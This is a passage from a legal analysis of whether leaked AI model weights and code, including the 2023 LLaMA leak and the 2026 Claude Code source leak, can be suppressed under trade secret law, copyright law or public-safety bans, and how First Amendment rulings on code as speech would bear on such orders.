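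Meta's handling of the release would also have hurt its case. On the morning of 2 March, hours before the torrent appeared, users of Meta's GitHub page were asking one another how to run the smaller models on their own graphics cards. Most of them had presumably received the weights from Meta. The senators thought the leak was predictable. Their letter is not evidence of what the law required, but a defendant could have made the same argument. Meta would have needed to show that recipients had a duty of confidentiality, and without one its trade secret claim looks weak.

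### The leaker, an early reposter and a late one

If the judge accepted that the weights had been secret until 2 March, the outcome for each person under the two-date test from 2004 would depend on whether the weights were still secret both when that person posted them and when the court acted.

Llamanon posted the weights while they were still secret. If llamanon was an approved researcher with a duty of confidentiality, the posting broke that duty, and if llamanon had lied to get approval, that was misrepresentation. Either would count as improper means. An injunction would have achieved little once other people were sharing the torrent, but Meta could still have sought damages, as the owner could in *Underwater Storage*. Meta might also have been able to find the leaker. Presser expected it to match the download link in the torrent to the person who had received it, though that person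 might not have been able to pay for the loss.

Knowledge would be easier to prove against an early reposter such as Presser, who posted a fast mirror two or three days after the leak, than it was against Bunner. Presser wrote that knowingly using a private link meant for someone else "may be illegal", and he knew that this link had leaked. He had also downloaded the weights from Meta's own servers, whereas Bunner had copied a program that someone else had already published. Meta could argue that using another person's link was itself improper.

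The harder issue is whether the weights were still secret that weekend. Meta could argue that only a few enthusiasts had the files, since the torrent was slow and Presser's first attempt was going to take more than 16 hours, and that the mirror turned a limited leak into a general one. But the torrent had been public for at least a day, with a link on the page where people interested in LLaMA went for help. Those people were the most likely to want the weights, and a long download does not stop a determined competitor. A claim against the early reposter would be arguable, but Meta would need evidence of how many people had the weights at the time, which DVD CCA lacked for DeCSS.

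Even if Meta had proved liability, an injunction would probably have come too late. DVD CCA got its order 25 days after filing suit. On the same schedule, a suit filed on 6 March would have produced an order at the end of the month, when people were already running LLaMA on laptops. An emergency order that weekend might have stopped the mirror but not the torrent.

Someone who first reposted the weights on 23 March, three weeks after the leak, would almost certainly not be liable for misappropriation. This person would probably have known about the leak, which had been in the news for over two weeks, but that would not matter because the weights were no longer secret. An injunction would fail for the same reason. Meta's copyright claim would not depend on secrecy, so if copyright protects the weights at all, Meta could have sent this person the same notice it sent about llama-dl.

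## Model weights as speech, property and secrets, 2024 to 2026

Meta's copyright claim over LLaMA never reached a court, and Meta never made a trade secret claim. Since then, lawyers have argued about which laws would let a company or a government remove leaked weights. The main candidates are copyright law, trade secret law and a public-safety ban on distribution. If posting weights counts as speech, the First Amendment limits what a court can order under any of them.

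### Are weights speech?

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked for comments on AI models whose weights are widely available. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Mozilla led a comment that other civil society groups and academics signed. There were reports at the time that the Commerce Department might put export controls on some AI systems. The signatories warned that courts might find that controls on publishing weights "implicate the First Amendment" and hinder scientific dialogue. They relied on cases that treat source code as speech.

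The law professor Rozenshtein (2024) replied in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ from source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas a computer mainly uses weights to turn an input into an output. Even a skilled engineer learns nothing from reading a model's billions of numbers, and has to run the model or analyze it with other software to understand it.

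Rozenshtein also borrowed an argument from Orin Kerr, another law professor, that a new padlock is not speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain it. Everything conveys information about itself, so if that were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover every object and act. This is a good answer to the point about scientific dialogue. Researchers learn a lot from weights, but chemists also learn from samples, and a ban on shipping a sample is not usually a ban on speech.

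He conceded that a ban might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, much as a ban on a video game would violate the rights of players who never look at its code. But he thought this would seldom matter, because most people use models through a company's servers and do not need the weights. That reasoning doesn't cover someone who can only get a model by downloading it. He also accepted that a person might post weights as a protest, though a court could still uphold a ban if the government's interest was important and unrelated to suppressing the message.

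The Supreme Court of California treated object code as protected expression in *Bunner* in 2003, reasoning that it expresses the same idea as the source code. Rozenshtein was therefore wrong to write that courts had avoided doing so. But a California court could follow that ruling and still hold that weights are not speech. A compiler makes object code from a program that a person wrote, so the idea in it is the programmer's, whereas nobody writes weights and there is no readable original behind them.

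### The gun file ruling of 2026

The latest appeal ruling on code as speech supports Rozenshtein's approach. Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit that publishes designs for 3D-printed guns, challenged a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give unlicensed people code that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a firearm. The group argued that all computer code is protected expression. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected this argument. It held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas.

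To decide whether code is protected speech, a court looks at its technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. The judges compared code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as tools. They also read *Corley*, the New York DeCSS appeal, as protecting code that one programmer shares with another, even as object code, but only sometimes what a programmer communicates to an ordinary user, and never a programmer's instructions to a computer.

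Under this approach, the answer for weights would depend on who posted them and why. A university group that posts weights with a paper so that others can examine them would have a reasonable case, while someone who posts a stolen model so that strangers can run it would have a poor one. Bunner, who had both purposes, would fall in between.

The judges did not decide whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed's complaint did not explain what its files were or how people used them. The group had turned down a chance to amend it. The ruling also does not bind California's courts. But the US Supreme Court may take up the issue. Defense Distributed (2026) has petitioned it to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response. The state filed its opposition on 25 November,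 and the petition is still pending (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026).

### Content neutrality since 2003

Even if weights are speech, a content-neutral order faces only the more lenient test. The 2003 majority called the injunction against Bunner content neutral because its purpose was to protect property. That reasoning is less secure since *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a town's rules that treated political, ideological and directional signs differently. The Court held that a law that singles out speech by its content on its face must pass the strictest test, even if the reason for the law is innocent. A defendant like Bunner could now argue that an order naming the CSS keys and algorithms singles out speech in this way and must pass the strictest test whatever its purpose.

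The argument would probably fail, because the judge was enforcing a statute that protects secrets on any subject. The Court has also narrowed *Reed* since. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), it held that a rule is not content based just because an official must read a sign to apply it. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it applied the lenient test to a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, because the law did not target particular content and the government was worried about data collection.

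*Reed* would matter more to a public safety law. If a legislature banned weights because of the information a model could provide, such as how to make a pathogen, the law would look like a restriction on content. A ban on distributing any model above a certain size would be easier to defend, though it would also cover many harmless models.

### Copyright

Copyright does not depend on secrecy and offers a quick way to get files removed, but it may not cover weights at all. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives two main reasons, the first being that US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an AI to someone who instructs a commissioned artist, because the machine, like the artist, decides how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley think the same applies to training, since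 developers choose the data and methods but an automated process sets each weight.

The second reason is that copyright excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning a model's inputs into outputs.

One objection is that copyright protects object code, which is also unreadable and functional. Copying a whole program as object code infringes, and downloading leaked weights also copies them whole. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code comes from source code that a person wrote. The same distinction separates weights from DeCSS in the speech debate, although Henderson and Lemley caution that copyright and free speech law may require different amounts of human control.

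A company might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. US law protects a creative selection, even of material that other people own. But developers often start with nearly everything they can collect from the web and filter it automatically, which is not very creative. Even a creative selection might not help, because a model does not reproduce the selection as such.

The strongest contrary view treats training as data compression. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, a 2024 paper, argues that weights may be a compressed copy of the training set or, more often, a derivative work, because the result is similar to the original but not identical. If so, copyright in the data extends to the weights. The paper leaves open whether a developer's choices of data, algorithms and parameters are enough to make the developer an author. A court might well be more willing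 than Henderson and Lemley to find authorship, especially if a team shaped the model carefully with data it wrote itself.

The compression theory is risky for AI companies, however. Most of the training data belongs to other people, so the theory would mainly give rights to authors and publishers, many of whom are already suing over training. A company that used it to get leaked weights taken down would give its opponents an argument to use against it.

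Takedown notices may work for a while even if copyright does not cover weights. A host that removes material promptly keeps its legal protection against infringement claims, so it has little reason to check whether the claim is sound. But if a user files a counter-notice, as Shawn Presser did over llama-dl, the company that sent the takedown notice would then have to prove in court that it owns a copyright.

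### Trade secrecy

Trade secret law does not require a human author, and it is well suited to weights that a company keeps on its own servers. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* states that the weights of frontier models "comfortably satisfy" the federal definition of a trade secret. Such a company would be in a better position than Meta, which sent LLaMA to outside researchers under a licence that did not clearly require confidentiality.

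Owners today can also use the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal statute that DVD CCA lacked. The law firm Venable explains in *When Proprietary Code Escapes* that, in extraordinary circumstances, the act lets a judge order the seizure of copies without first hearing the other side. Seizure could be very useful against an employee who has walked out with a hard drive, but it would do little about a torrent. Venable warns companies not to "confuse takedown with recovery".

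AI companies bring trade secret suits partly because other protection for their technology is thin, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. But they tend to sue rivals and former employees, not republishers. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI because it had not shown that OpenAI induced an xAI engineer to steal secrets (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Because that dispute was about who was responsible for a theft, it offers no guidance on when a leaked file stops being secret.

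A Texas appeal in September 2026 concerned methods of labeling road data to train self-driving trucks. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, used the case to point out that a secret can lose value without leaking if newer technology makes it less useful. The same is true of model weights. The studios needed CSS for as long as people owned DVD players, but better models may appear within months. By the time a court rules, the weights may have little commercial value left to protect, even if the model is still dangerous.

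Courts have also had few chances to apply *Bunner* to weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. The LLaMA leak presumably does not count as theft because Meta had given the weights to researchers it approved. If a company's weights did get out, trade secret law would protect them only until enough people had a copy. Copyright would outlast the leak, but it probably does not cover weights.

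### The Claude Code leak

The closest recent test involved source code. On 31 March 2026 the AI company Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a program that uses its Claude models to write software. Version 2.1.88, on a public registry of software packages, included a source map, a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the original code. *The Claude Source Code Leak*, in the newsletter The Innovation Attorney (2026), put the total at 512,000 lines in 1,906 files. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the cause was "human error, not a security breach". The leak did not expose the weights of the Claude models.

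A researcher pointed out the file on X before dawn on the US East Coast, and copies reached GitHub within hours. Late that day GitHub received a copyright notice from Anthropic naming one repository and nearly 100 forks. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* quotes a note in which GitHub explained that Anthropic had alleged that "all or most of the forks" infringed equally. Meta had made the same allegation about llama-dl.

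Many of the disabled repositories were forks of a public repository that Anthropic maintains for bug reports and fixes, and contained no leaked code. Anthropic soon cut the request back to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Accounts of the leak often treat the original figure as a count of leaked copies. For example, Freire (2026) writes in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* that the requests removed over 8,000 copies of the code, which must be too high.

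GitHub (2025) had also applied an earlier Anthropic notice to a network of 438 repositories, citing the same allegation and a network of more than 100 members. A company that makes this allegation about a large network can therefore get far more repositories taken down than it has checked. Fast removal may harm people who have nothing to do with the leak.

Acting quickly also failed to contain the code. Before GitHub could process the requests, a developer had used AI to translate the whole program into Python, another programming language. The new repository, Claw-Code, collected 100,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, in a day. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* attributes it to the Korean developer Sigrid Jin, working with OpenAI's Codex, and reports that its creators deny using any Anthropic files. Freire thinks Anthropic could still object if the rewrite copied creative parts of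 the original, but he thinks this would be much harder to show than direct copying. The rewrite was still online two weeks later.

Another weakness in Anthropic's copyright claim was that Claude had reportedly written about 90% of Claude Code, and US copyright does not cover work that an AI produces alone. Freire points out that the engineers' choices in selecting and arranging the code could still qualify. Those choices are easier to identify in a program than in billions of weights, so Anthropic probably had a better copyright claim over Claude Code than it would have over a leaked model.

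Anthropic's trade secret claim was weaker. Anyone who downloaded version 2.1.88 got the code through Anthropic's distribution channel, and The Innovation Attorney argues that this is not improper means. An earlier version had exposed its code in February 2025, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic took reasonable care. The newsletter overlooks a federal provision that also covers people who know that a secret reached them by accident. But that provision applies only while the information is still secret, and under the reasoning of the 2004 *Bunner* ruling, the code may have stopped being secret within hours.

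Nobody can translate weights into another language in this way. The closest equivalent is distillation, training a new model on an existing model's outputs. It takes much more computing power than rewriting a program, and it does not require a leak, because anyone who can use the model can collect its outputs.

### How leaked weights differ from DeCSS

Some physical differences make weights easier to suppress than DeCSS. DeCSS was a tiny program that people could rewrite in a few lines, and nobody can shorten a large model that much. The biggest models need data-center chips that few people own, and anyone who rents them depends on a company that a court can reach. People also look for large models on only a few websites, so a handful of requests could remove the copies that are easiest to find. Removing them might slow a leak in its first hours, when an injunction has the best chance of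 preserving a secret.

The size of LLaMA's weights did little to slow their leak, which suggests that size offers limited protection. A current frontier model would be harder to shrink to fit on a laptop, but a well-funded group would not need to shrink it.

Torrents make suppression harder because no central host exists to receive a takedown notice. Freire notes that such notices work only against centralized platforms, and that decentralized mirrors kept hosting the Claude Code files. Weights are also easy to alter. Training a model a little further, or storing its numbers less precisely, produces a different file that does much the same thing, so a host that searches for exact copies will miss it.

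The thief's motive also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects attackers to range from amateur hackers to governments. A rival company or a government that steals a model for its own use has good reason not to share it. The weights would then still be secret, so the 2004 ruling would not prevent an injunction. A court could stop a rival within its jurisdiction, but a foreign intelligence agency would ignore the order.

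The largest legal difference is the purpose of the order. The injunction against Bunner protected commercial secrecy, so it had no purpose once the secret was out. A government ban on distributing dangerous weights would still have a purpose after a leak, just as the ban in *Corley* did not depend on whether CSS was secret.

The safety argument has a precedent in the dispute over Defense Distributed's gun files, described in *Is Code Protected Speech?* (von Sohsten, 2026). In 2013 the State Department, citing export control law, ordered the group to take its files down. The group sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let it post the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that nobody could recall the files once they were online, so wrongly allowing the group to post them would do permanent harm, while wrongly refusing would do only temporary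 harm. This is a strong argument for acting before a release, but a much weaker one after a leak, because the permanent harm has already begun.

If weights are not speech, a public safety ban would be easy to defend. If they are, even the lenient test would require the government to show that the ban reduces the danger. The number of people who already have the file would then matter again, because it would help show how much the ban could still achieve. Judge Kaplan's reasoning in New York, that a court can stop one person from spreading material that others are already spreading, would help the government, but less so if anyone could find the same weights in a minute.

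The government settled the gun case in 2018. A State Department spokesman later said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds. The Third Circuit's approach would improve the government's chances in a case over model weights, unless the US Supreme Court takes the new case and rejects that approach.
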